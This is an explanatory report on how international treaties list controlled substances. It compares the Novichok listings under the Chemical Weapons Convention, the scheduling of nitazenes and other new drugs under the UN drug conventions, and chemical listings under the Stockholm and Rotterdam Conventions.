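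The listing changed the rules for people who lawfully handle the agents, such as scientists who test protective masks or antidotes. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a party may work with Schedule 1 chemicals at one small-scale plant, one site for research on protection, and one or more research, medical or pharmaceutical sites. It must give the OPCW the location and a technical description of each, normally 180 days before a new site opens, and report every year on past and planned work. Inspectors visit the sites, and parties must notify the OPCW when they transfer the chemicals to one another.

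Much looser rules apply to unlisted chemicals. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must declare themselves but need not name what they make. The OPCW's secretariat told the advisers in 2011 that it could not tell from declarations whether any plant was producing unlisted Novichok agents.

A government with a secret weapons programme would presumably hide it whether or not its chemicals were listed. But listing a chemical in Schedule 1 makes such a programme easier to expose, because any stock at an undeclared site then breaks the rules and an accuser no longer has to prove intent.

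The general-purpose criterion is weakest where a state claims a permitted purpose. Law enforcement is one such purpose, and negotiators left the term ambiguous so that they could agree on the whole text, according to *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a daily conference report by CBW Events. Some governments have been interested in drugs that act on the brain to make people unconscious. The agent Russian forces used to end a Moscow theatre siege in 2002 reportedly contained opioids related to fentanyl.

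Australia, Switzerland and the United States drafted a decision stating that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement, instead of asking for the drugs to be listed. The parties adopted a decision to that effect by vote in December 2021. It narrows the law enforcement exception for a whole type of use, so it also applies to drugs that chemists have yet to make.

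### Why nobody proposed a listing for two decades

Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, published structures of the agents in a 2008 book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered his claims in April 2011. According to the *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), they found that nobody had confirmed the claims and no scientific journal had published peer-reviewed work on the chemicals. Some of the structures fell under a broad entry in Schedule 2, which requires declarations above one tonne, but the secretariat had no record of any such declaration. In October 2012 the advisers again had too little peer-reviewed information for a technical assessment.

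Peer-reviewed evidence is a sensible requirement for most chemistry but hard to obtain for a secret weapon. The scientists who knew most about the agents had worked in a military programme and could not publish freely, and few others had a reason to make them. The advisers did see a risk in this lack of knowledge, and in 2011 they urged the OPCW to learn more about such chemicals. In 2012 they warned that inspection teams could not identify an unlisted poison without sending samples to outside laboratories, which they called "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons".

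The advisers could not propose a listing themselves, because Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows only a party to start the procedure. The party must supply the information needed to judge the proposal, so a government that proposed Novichok agents before 2018 would have had to reveal what it knew about a weapons programme, either its own or another state's. There was also little obvious urgency, because the general ban already covered the agents.

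### The Salisbury attack

The attack on the Skripals took place on 4 March 2018. Russia rejected Britain's accusations as "unfounded" and "absolutely unacceptable", and suggested that Britain use the Convention's procedure for asking another party to clarify its conduct. Britain instead asked the OPCW to send a team, which collected its own samples from the victims and the surroundings. The laboratories that tested the samples confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The word Novichok does not appear in the public summary of 12 April or in the current schedules.

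Russia then disputed the laboratory work. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited what he said were one laboratory's findings. The OPCW replied that the substance he referred to was part of its quality control and had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Britain's ambassador, Peter Wilson, said that Russia had either hacked the laboratories or made the claim up.

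On 30 June two people in Amesbury, a town near Salisbury, came into contact with the same agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died in July.

By then several governments wanted the agent on the schedules. Guatemala raised the idea at a Council meeting on 4 April. Two weeks later Italy called for action, and Russia recommended that the OPCW's Director-General prepare a draft decision. According to Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, these governments had not fully understood that a party had to make a formal request. Russia's ambassador later presented his country as an initiator of the update (Shulgin 2019, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). Russia had, in effect, denied using the agent while supporting controls on agents of that kind.

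In July 2018 the scientific advisers recommended considering a change to the schedules, and on 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed one.

### Article XV step by step

Article XV has two procedures for changing the convention. An amendment to the main text passes only if a majority of all 193 parties vote for it and none votes against, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Under paragraph 4, all changes to the chemical schedules instead follow the procedure in paragraph 5, which gives no party a veto and requires no ratification.

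The table compares the rules in paragraph 5 with the dates of the two proposals. Days are counted from the date the OPCW received each proposal, using 16 October 2018 for the joint one.

| Step | Rule | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party submits a text | At any time | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018, received the next day |
| The Director-General evaluates it | Within 60 days | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
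| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | Within 90 days | Approved 14 January 2019 (day 90) | Rejected 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| Any party may object | Within 90 days of receiving the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| The Conference of the States Parties decides | At its next session, if a party has objected | Adopted 27 November 2019 | Adopted in modified form 27 November 2019 |
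| The Director-General notifies all parties | After the decision | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| The change enters into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The 41-member Council approved the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it, and its mission called the proposal politically motivated. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the mission also objected that the three sponsors had left out some of the known agents.

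Russia's own proposal covered five groups of chemicals. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reported in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that the OPCW's secretariat judged that four met the guidelines for Schedule 1 and that the fifth might not. Canada's deputy representative said that Russia refused to remove the fifth group, and because Russia had submitted the five as a package, the Council rejected them all. Iran's Young Journalists Club, in *UK, US join countries opposing Russia's plan to expand ban* (2019), put the vote at 20 to 9, with 10 abstentions. The Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes".

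There was also a legal dispute over this vote. In March 2019 the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW (2019) sent the secretariat a note on the procedure, under which the Council has to make a recommendation to the parties. The Conference's later decision on the joint proposal records a Council recommendation, while its decision on the Russian proposal mentions only an "outcome" that the secretariat had passed on. Article XV has no rule for a proposal on which the Council makes no recommendation. Burundi's objection made the question less pressing, because both proposals then went to the Conference.

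If Russia had not objected, the joint proposal would have counted as approved in mid-April 2019 and could have entered into force in October. The objection therefore delayed the listing by about eight months.

### How both proposals passed

Russia and the three sponsors negotiated through the spring and summer, with the secretariat taking part. On 24 September 2019 Russia submitted a new version of its proposal without the fifth group. McLeish writes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that this opened the way to consensus. The two sides could not agree on a single text, so the Conference considered two proposals on 27 November. The chair passed both with a single strike of the gavel. No delegation asked to speak, and the room applauded.

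Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, writes that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its additions. A vote two days later suggests that Russia may also have wanted to avoid defeat. The Conference adopted the OPCW's budget over Russian and Chinese opposition by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. The budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against and got 85 per cent. If governments had voted the same way on the schedules, the joint proposal would have passed without Russia's consent, and Russia's proposal would have failed.

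The sponsors also had reasons to avoid a vote. In June 2018 a majority had outvoted Russia and others to give the OPCW the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The losing side still called that decision illegitimate, and its cost was part of the budget dispute. A listing adopted by vote would still have been legally binding, but Russia could have called it illegitimate too.

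The compromise also made the new entries look less like a judgment against Russia. The parties listed a set of Soviet weapons together with a group of carbamates, nerve agents of a different chemical type that American scientists had studied for military use during the Cold War.

### Which day the listing took effect

The listing entered into force on 7 June 2020. The OPCW's guidance counts 180 days from 10 December 2019, when the Director-General notified the parties. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but this is probably a slip, because the source he cites, the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), gives 7 June. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 for Canada.

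The Canadian date may mark a step in Canadian law, since the OPCW had told parties to review their legislation and work out how to carry out the changes at home. It cannot mark the start of Canada's duties under the treaty, because a schedule change binds all parties on the same day.

The new duties came in gradually. The Convention has no rules for laboratories already working with a chemical when the parties list it, so the secretariat had to adapt the existing rules. It let such work continue instead of requiring a 180-day pause, and set 2 October 2020 as the deadline for declaring work that would continue into 2021. The first reports on past work were due on 31 March 2021, and inspectors who found newly listed chemicals before then were to record them without legal consequences for the state. The reporting system was therefore not fully working until about three years after the Salisbury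 attack.

### Whole families, and what they left out

The two decisions added four entries to Schedule 1. Two cover large families of Novichok agents, including the one used in Salisbury. Another covers a single Novichok agent, and the last covers the carbamates.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands wrote their proposal to cover families of chemicals because a chemist can change one part of a nerve agent and still have a nerve agent. Multiplying out the options in the text, while ignoring branched forms, ring shapes and salts, gives more than 6,000 chemicals in each of the two families. Russia's wording covered six chemicals in the first group and one in the second.

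Russia's complaint that the joint proposal was too narrow was therefore only partly right. The joint proposal covered only two groups of chemicals but included many variants of each. The Russian text covered more groups, but its Novichok entries included very few variants. The final schedule kept the joint proposal's broad wording for the two shared groups and added the other two groups from the Russian list.

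The joint proposal gave one example from each of its two families of chemicals, but neither example had a registry number until after the proposal. The OPCW still decided that both families met the criteria for Schedule 1.

The chemist Stefano Costanzi and the weapons policy specialist Gregory Koblentz had recommended much the same compromise in a journal article before the Conference met. They favoured the joint proposal plus the third and fourth Russian groups, and they wanted Russia to drop the fifth. After the Conference, Costanzi's website, Costanzi Research, recommended widening the entry for the single Novichok agent to cover that agent's whole family, and adding another family that Mirzayanov had described. It also called for a thorough assessment of whether the schedules should cover the main ingredients of Novichok agents.

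### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

In August 2020, less than three months after the listing took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help. Laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that was not on any of the schedules. Kelle writes that it combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. The Russian government denied any part in the poisoning, as it had with Salisbury.

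The case exposed a gap like the one Costanzi and Koblentz had warned about. The new entries cover thousands of variants, but a related agent could still fall outside them. Nobody has shown that the makers of the agent used in this case chose it for that reason. Manufacturers in the drug trade alter molecules to stay outside the law, but a poisoner gains no legal advantage by doing so, because the general ban also covers unlisted agents. An unfamiliar agent might have been harder to detect, but the laboratories identified this one.

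Listing the nerve agent before the Salisbury attack would probably not have prevented it, because a state willing to poison an opponent would hardly have declared its supply. Listing would also have made little difference to the penalties other governments could impose. The EU and the United States used their own laws to sanction the Russian operatives they held responsible, and none of those laws depended on the Convention's schedules.

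The Convention has stronger tools for such disputes, including formal requests for clarification and short-notice inspections on another party's territory. Britain did not invoke the formal clarification procedures over Salisbury. Kelle suggested that the parties discuss when they would be willing to use these tools, and whether they need new ones for attacks on individuals.

The listing has improved detection. In March 2021 and March 2022 the Executive Council added laboratory data on newly listed chemicals to the OPCW's reference database, which inspectors use to analyse samples on site. This partly fixes the weakness the advisers pointed out in 2012, though only for the chemicals in the database. Kelle takes these additions as a sign that some parties have declarable work on the new agents, but he could not establish how many.

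A party that wanted to list the Navalny agent would have to submit a new proposal. If nobody objected and each step took as long as Article XV allows, the new entry would bind all parties about a year later.

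## New synthetic drugs under the UN drug conventions

Many new drugs of abuse are synthetic chemicals that act like a banned drug but are not on the lists of banned drugs. Some makers alter a known molecule slightly, and others follow recipes from old pharmaceutical research. They choose substitutes to get round the law, unlike refrigerant makers, who moved from CFCs to HFCs because the law pushed them towards a substitute.

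Two treaties list the drugs under international control. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers most other drugs, including hallucinogens, stimulants, sedatives and synthetic imitations of cannabis. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, adds substances to these lists in most years.

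### How the conventions add a drug

A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need control. WHO can do this without waiting for a government to act first, unlike the OPCW's scientific advisers.

WHO then takes advice from its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent scientists who review how a drug acts, how much harm it does and whether it has medical uses. The committee meets in private. But according to WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026), outsiders could send written statements to the meeting scheduled for 19 to 22 October 2026 or ask to speak at an online session on the meeting's first day.

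Under the 1961 Convention, WHO compares a substance with the drugs already listed. It must find that the substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects, or that it can be converted into one of those drugs, according to the English text in *Enkelvoudig Verdrag inzake verdovende middelen, 1961* (1987), published in Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series. WHO can sometimes make this comparison before anyone has studied the substance closely. In October 2023 its committee recommended listing the opioid butonitazene, although it had found no human or animal studies of dependence. CND Blog (2024), a site that covers the Commission's meetings, reported that the committee relied on how the drug works in the body and on reports of poisonings and seizures. The OPCW's advisers, by contrast, had too little published research on Novichok agents to assess them in 2012.

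The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) is stricter because it also requires WHO to have sufficient evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that makes it a public health and social problem. The Commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it may refuse a listing for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons.

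| | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Controls during the review | The Commission can order them | Each party considers them for itself |
| Votes needed | Simple majority of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Date the listing binds | When a party receives notice | 180 days after the notice goes out |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |
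| Time to ask for a review | 90 days | 180 days |

The simple majority comes from the Commission's rules of procedure, because the 1961 Convention does not set one.

A party that opts out of a 1971 listing must give its reasons in writing. For drugs in the two strictest schedules, it must still license manufacture and trade, require prescriptions, control imports and exports, and punish offences. The ozone convention, by contrast, lets a party that objects to a new annex entry avoid it entirely. Under both drug treaties, a party can also ask the Economic and Social Council to overturn a listing. The listing stays in force during the review, so an appeal does not delay it the way Russia's objection delayed the Novichok listing.

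### The votes of March 2026

In March 2026 the Commission listed two nitazenes, a family of opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, and MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid. It approved one of the nitazene listings by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining, and the other two listings by 49 to none each, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026).

The committee had reviewed the substances from 20 to 22 October 2025, and WHO sent its recommendations to the Secretary-General on 27 November, according to the Council of the EU. The Secretary-General notified governments on 29 May 2026, eleven weeks after the Commission's session closed. The nitazene listings took effect that day and the cannabinoid listing on 25 November, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime notice *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). For the nitazenes,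 the process took just over seven months from the first day of the review, and about a third of that time passed between the close of the session and the notification.

Most of the delay comes before the review. Laboratories first reported the two nitazenes in 2021 and 2023, and MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015. Reports of MDMB-FUBINACA rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. WHO's representative linked the increase to a new one-step method of making the drug from easily available ingredients.

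The votes were nearly unanimous even though governments on the Commission now disagree about much else. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, says the same session showed that the Commission's tradition of consensus had ended. Governments had little to gain by opposing the new listings, since the three substances are made in clandestine laboratories and WHO had found no medical use for any of them.

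Older drugs divide the Commission more. In December 2020 it voted only 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 Convention. At the Commission's December 2026 meeting, Hungary disowned its 2020 votes against two of WHO's cannabis recommendations, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes* (2026), a newsletter article from a group that campaigns for drug law reform.

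Listing a medicine is also more difficult because controls could make it harder to treat patients and animals. In March 2026 Kenya asked WHO to evaluate tramadol, a painkiller, and to continue discussing ketamine, an anaesthetic. The United States wanted the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, to look into controls on xylazine and medetomidine, two veterinary sedatives that traffickers mix with fentanyl.

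### The nitazenes, one name after another

Chemists at the Swiss company CIBA first made nitazenes in the 1950s while looking for painkillers. No regulator ever approved one, largely because they can stop a patient's breathing. The 1961 Convention listed two of them, etonitazene and clonitazene, and the others interested mainly researchers. The review *Nitazenes* records only two cases of nitazenes appearing outside research before 2019: recreational use in Moscow that killed ten people in 1998, and a man in Utah who made one for himself in 2003. In 2019 laboratories in Europe, Canada and the United States began to find another nitazene, isotonitazene.

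The Commission has added nitazenes every year since 2021. The table shows five for which researchers or UNODC give the year of first detection.

| Nitazene | First detected on the market | International listing |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazene | 2019 | 2021 |
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 2021 | 2026 |
| N-desethyl isotonitazene | 2022 | 2025 |
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 2023 | 2026 |
| Fluetonitazepyne | 2024 (Europe) | Not listed as of March 2026 |

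Metonitazene joined the list in 2022, protonitazene and two others in 2023, and butonitazene in 2024. In 2025 the Commission voted on four nitazenes, including N-desethyl isotonitazene (CND Blog, *Plenary — Wednesday morning session*, 2025). The treaty now lists fourteen nitazenes, including the two from 1961.

Makers have begun producing nitazenes that did not come from the original 1950s research. N-desethyl isotonitazene was one of the first, according to *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids*. Another, fluetonitazepyne, is a fluorinated version of a nitazene that the Commission listed in 2023. People may also take nitazenes without knowing it. *Post‐Mortem Identification and Toxicological Findings of Fluetonitazepyne and Isotonitazepyne* notes that N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene has turned up in counterfeit oxycodone tablets in Australia.

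*Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* reports a nitazene found in street drugs. UNODC's early warning system had already received reports of 30 others. Nitazenes typically carry a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, but this one has a different group in its place. A listing that defined the family by its nitro group would therefore miss it, much as the newly listed Novichok families did not cover the agent used on Navalny.

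### How far the lists lag behind

UNODC calls such drugs new psychoactive substances. By March 2025 it had recorded 1,300 since its records began. A year later UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) put the total at 1,444. The later paper *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene* gives 1,446, found in 153 countries since 2008. The Commission listed five of these substances in 2025 and three in 2026, while the count rose by about 140 between the two sessions. The great majority of the substances UNODC has counted are not scheduled under either treaty.

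The gap exaggerates the problem, because many of these substances are rare or soon disappear. UNODC's data help WHO choose the most harmful, common and persistent ones for review. Even so, many are in circulation. Laboratories detected 726 new psychoactive substances in 2024, the highest yearly figure so far, according to UNODC data reported in the Mexican newspaper Crónica's *ONU adopta iniciativa de México contra producción ilícita de drogas sintéticas* (2026). That is about half of all those ever recorded.

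A listing also depends on governments to enforce it. The treaties bind every party to control a listed drug, but the UN has no police force to make them do so. According to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), the United States told the March 2026 session that international scheduling was inadequate because it was voluntary. Under the treaties, it is mandatory. The US delegation also complained that fewer than half of all states had sent the Control Board their required estimates on time, and that 27 had sent nothing about drug ingredients for more than ten years.

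### Family listings and other national laws

Some governments now control new drugs without waiting for the Commission on Narcotic Drugs to act. The United States temporarily listed fentanyl-related substances as a family in February 2018, and Congress made the listing permanent in 2025. It covers any compound not listed separately that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. Prosecutors do not have to show that the compound has fentanyl's effects.

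China placed the whole fentanyl family under national control in May 2019 and has since done the same for synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes. It still adds single substances too. On 17 June 2026 it announced controls on 16 more, effective two weeks later, which brought its list to 412 substances in addition to the three families, according to *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua. After the March votes, China recommended this approach to the Commission.

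The United States also has an analogue law, passed in 1986. It treats an unlisted substance as a strictly controlled drug if the two are substantially similar in structure and effect and the seller intends people to consume the substance. Unlike a family listing, this law requires similarity to be argued in each case, and expert witnesses can disagree about it. US officials can also ban a single substance for two years, or three if necessary, while they gather evidence for a permanent listing.

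Other laws depend on what a drug does. Singapore told the Commission that since 2024 it has controlled substances by their capacity to produce a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for legitimate use. The United Kingdom bans the supply of psychoactive substances that are not already controlled, and it has added a family listing for nitazenes. These effect-based laws resemble the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons because they cover drugs that nobody has yet made. Unlike that criterion, they depend mainly on the drug's action in the body and not on the holder's intent.

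The two treaties are poorly suited to listing whole families of compounds. Under each, WHO makes findings about "the substance", and it cannot easily show that compounds nobody has made or sold are open to abuse. Parties may adopt stricter national rules, so one country can ban a whole family while its neighbour controls only the members that the Commission has named.

### Objections to family listings

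Chemically related drugs can differ greatly in their effects. In animal tests of pain relief, some nitazenes are about as strong as morphine and others a thousand times stronger, according to *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects*. Listing a whole chemical family may also cover compounds that have no effect, and someone could face a long prison sentence for selling one.

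The same paper illustrates the medical objection, because it reports a new nitazene as a possible treatment for pain and opioid addiction. A family listing would place such a compound under strict controls before anyone had tested it. Under Schedule I of the 1971 Convention, for example, scientists need special authorisation, must work in government-run or government-approved establishments, and must keep detailed records. These requirements might deter many laboratories from studying a listed compound.

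Supporters of family listings reply that both conventions allow scientific use and let the Commission move a substance to a looser schedule or remove it. The 2025 US law also eased the registration rules for researchers. Scientists found the new nitazene after US officials had put several of its relatives on their strictest schedule, which shows that strict controls do not end research, though not how many projects they may have prevented.

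The objection about harmless compounds matters less in practice, because dealers have little reason to sell a drug with no effect. It matters more in court, where a family listing removes the need to prove that the substance was dangerous. A government could address it by letting defendants show that the substance was not dangerous.

### Whether listing reduces supply or harm

Fentanyl has been on the international list since the 1960s. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* reports that US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from 0.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 9.9 in 2018, and attributes the rise largely to fentanyl and its analogues. International control had limited the legal trade in fentanyl but did not prevent an illegal one.

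*The nitazene epidemic in Estonia* uses forensic, health and death records for 2015 to 2024, which allow a closer look at the listing of individual drugs. The country's forensic institute reported its first nitazene, 3.6 grams of isotonitazene, on 11 October 2019. Small seizures continued in 2020 and 2021. Metonitazene and protonitazene reached the market in 2022 and became the country's predominant opioids.

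Other nitazenes replaced isotonitazene soon after its international listing in 2021, as one would expect if dealers were avoiding a newly banned drug. But metonitazene and protonitazene stayed on the market after their listings in 2022 and 2023. The records show that a listed drug can remain dominant. Because they cover one small country and include no comparison group, they cannot show what would have happened without the listings.

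Family listings may have changed what dealers sell, though perhaps not for the better. Researchers have linked the US and Chinese fentanyl bans to the spread of nitazenes and other opioids outside the fentanyl family. Isotonitazene appeared soon after both bans, which supports the link but does not prove it. China was a major source of fentanyl and its ingredients, so its ban affected many countries at once and left few unaffected ones for comparison. Nitazenes also spread in Estonia, where fentanyl was uncommon at the time.

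Controls on ingredients may have a clearer effect. The EU told the Commission in March 2026 that listing some of the chemicals used to make amphetamine-type drugs had disrupted the trade, and that criminals took two years to find alternatives. The EU gave no figures and had supported the listings. The Control Board reported that its online platform had stopped the diversion of three tonnes of a fentanyl ingredient in March 2025, enough for up to 1.6 billion fatal doses. That is an estimate of what traffickers could have made, not of how many deaths were prevented.

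## Industrial chemicals under the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions

The Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions are treaties on dangerous chemicals that share a secretariat and many of their parties, and their conferences have met together since 2013. The Stockholm Convention obliges its 186 parties to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 parties, regulates trade in listed chemicals without banning them. Under its procedure, called prior informed consent, each country decides whether to accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies respect that decision.

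In Geneva in spring 2025, governments added chemicals more readily to the Stockholm Convention than to the Rotterdam Convention, even though Rotterdam is the milder treaty. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the Stockholm parties listed all three chemicals that their experts had recommended, while the Rotterdam parties listed two out of ten.

### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

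Any party to the Stockholm Convention can propose a chemical for listing. The proposal goes to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, made up of 31 experts nominated by governments from the five UN regions. The committee first applies the screening criteria in Annex D of the convention, as set out in the NUS Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001).

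| Criterion | Main test |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment |
| Build-up in living things | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, solubility in a fat-like solvent more than 100,000 times that in water |
| Long-range transport | Measurements far from any source, or a half-life in air above two days |
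| Harm | Evidence of damage to health or the environment, or toxicity data that point to it |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down. At the threshold for soil, a sixteenth of a spill would remain in the ground after two years. The committee can also accept other evidence, such as measurements in wildlife, so a chemical that narrowly misses one of the numerical thresholds can still qualify.

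In the second stage, the committee writes a risk profile to judge whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough harm to justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop the proposal. In the third stage, the committee evaluates the chemical's uses, the substitutes and the cost of controls. It then recommends listing the chemical in Annex A (elimination), Annex B (restriction) or Annex C (unintentional releases from industry).

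The conference of the parties decides whether to list a chemical. Unlike the UN drug commission, which must accept WHO's medical findings, it can depart from the committee's advice, but it has never overturned a recommendation. The parties first seek consensus. If that fails, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt the listing, as they did in 2015 when India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative.

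A party can avoid being bound by a new listing in two ways. Under the objection procedure, it has a year to tell the treaty's depositary that it cannot accept the change, according to the notice in the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annex A to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2022). Some states, including Canada, instead declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it. For Canada, listings that the conference adopted between 2011 and 2019 came into force together on 1 August 2022, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). Parties that made this declaration are known as "opt-in" parties.

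In May 2025, India asked late in the negotiations for a wider exemption for a chemical in PVC plastic, to allow its use indoors. The EU and others refused to reopen the compromise, and the EU suggested that India deal with the matter nationally, since the listing would not bind it automatically (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 8 May 2025*). The final text still excluded indoor living spaces from the exemption.

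### From twelve chemicals to thirty-seven

The Stockholm Convention's original list, nicknamed the "dirty dozen", consisted mainly of chemicals that industry had already abandoned, though old stocks remained. The parties added nine chemicals in 2009, one each in 2011 and 2013, three in 2015, two each in 2017 and 2019, one in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2025. These 25 additions brought the total to 37 listings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count of 19 additions matches the number added through 2022.

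Newer candidates are harder to deal with because many products still contain them. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which have many industrial uses, were under review for ten years before the parties listed them in 2017. In 2025 the parties considered medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which make plastics flexible and durable. The review committee believed it had settled which molecules the entry should cover, but the parties reopened the question. Talks continued into the second week, after many delegations' specialists had gone home.

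### UV-328 from proposal to effect

In May 2020, Switzerland proposed listing UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. The committee found in January 2021 that it met the screening criteria, adopted its risk profile a year later and recommended elimination in September 2022. The conference listed it on 5 May 2023, and the listing took effect in February 2025 for parties that had neither opted out nor reserved the right to ratify. The process took four years and nine months, nearly three times as long as the Novichok listing took from its first formal proposal.

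The Stockholm Convention normally lets a party register an exemption for five years, with one possible extension of five more. For UV-328, the parties accepted longer periods. Manufacturers may use it in replacement parts for vehicles, industrial machines and some instrument displays until the equipment wears out or until 2044, whichever comes first. For medical displays, the parties must review the exemption by 2041. The exemption covers only parts that originally contained UV-328, so that nobody can introduce new uses as "replacements" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023*).

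Aircraft were not on the list of exemptions, because the airline industry had assured the committee that it was already moving to substitutes for its sealing tapes and adhesives. That assurance was wrong, and the substance turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each contained only 8 or 9 grams, and together they held about 35 kilograms, but countries awaiting deliveries risked breaking the treaty. Several parties opted out of the listing.

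In 2025, Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for UV-328 under the Stockholm Convention, and the parties agreed to reopen a listing for the first time. The exemption allows UV-328 in certain aircraft tapes, adhesives and coatings until the end of 2030 at the latest. Many delegates worried that companies would stop giving the committee information if they could win exemptions later. The parties therefore called the case extraordinary and strongly urged one another not to use the amendment procedure this way again. This probably won't deter other industries that overlooked a use, since the request succeeded.

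### Exemptions as the price of a listing

The table shows how the exemptions compare across recent listings.

| Listing | Main exemptions |
|---|---|
| PFHxS, a fluorinated chemical (2022) | None |
| Methoxychlor, a pesticide (2023) | None |
| Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant (2023) | Repairs and replacement parts for aircraft, weapons, vehicles and machines, until 2044 at the latest; medical devices, with a review by 2041 |
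| Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide (2025) | Named combinations of crop and pest, locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and wood-boring insects and termites in building foundations |
| MCCPs (2025) | Some flexible PVC, cables, sealants, metalworking fluids and ammunition, in some cases until 2041 |
| Long-chain PFCAs, used to repel water and grease (2025) | Replacement semiconductors, and parts for vehicles no longer in mass production |

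The committee already considers whether each known use has a substitute, and it had not thought many of the 2025 exemptions were necessary. Governments asked for them at the conference, where no expert body reviewed the requests. The EU asked parties not to do this, although it had sought defence exemptions for MCCPs. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic pollution, had warned in *BRS COP 2023* (2023) that exemptions were a growing problem when safer alternatives existed.

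Governments that wanted the chlorpyrifos exemptions cited food security and said that the substitutes were unproven in their countries. Refusing the exemptions might also have led to more opt-outs, as happened with UV-328. An exempted use is limited and has an end date, while a party that opts out has no duty under the listing.

End dates can be extended, however. In 2025 South Korea obtained four more years, until June 2030, for firefighting foams containing two families of fluorinated chemicals that were listed earlier. DDT, one of the original twelve listed chemicals, remains in use against malaria under a restriction that the parties review at each conference. A Stockholm listing of a widely used chemical therefore works more like a phase-out schedule with exceptions than an immediate ban.

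### How a Rotterdam listing works

Under the Rotterdam Convention, when countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical and their notifications meet the treaty's criteria, the Chemical Review Committee recommends listing it and drafts a guidance document for importers. Developing countries can also propose listing a pesticide product that causes severe harm under local conditions.

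The conference can add the chemical to Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention only by consensus. The listing then binds every party from a date the conference sets. For example, the conference listed the pesticide carbosulfan in May 2025, with effect for all parties from 22 October 2025. A party cannot opt out or request an exemption, so a government that wants to avoid a listing has to prevent its adoption.

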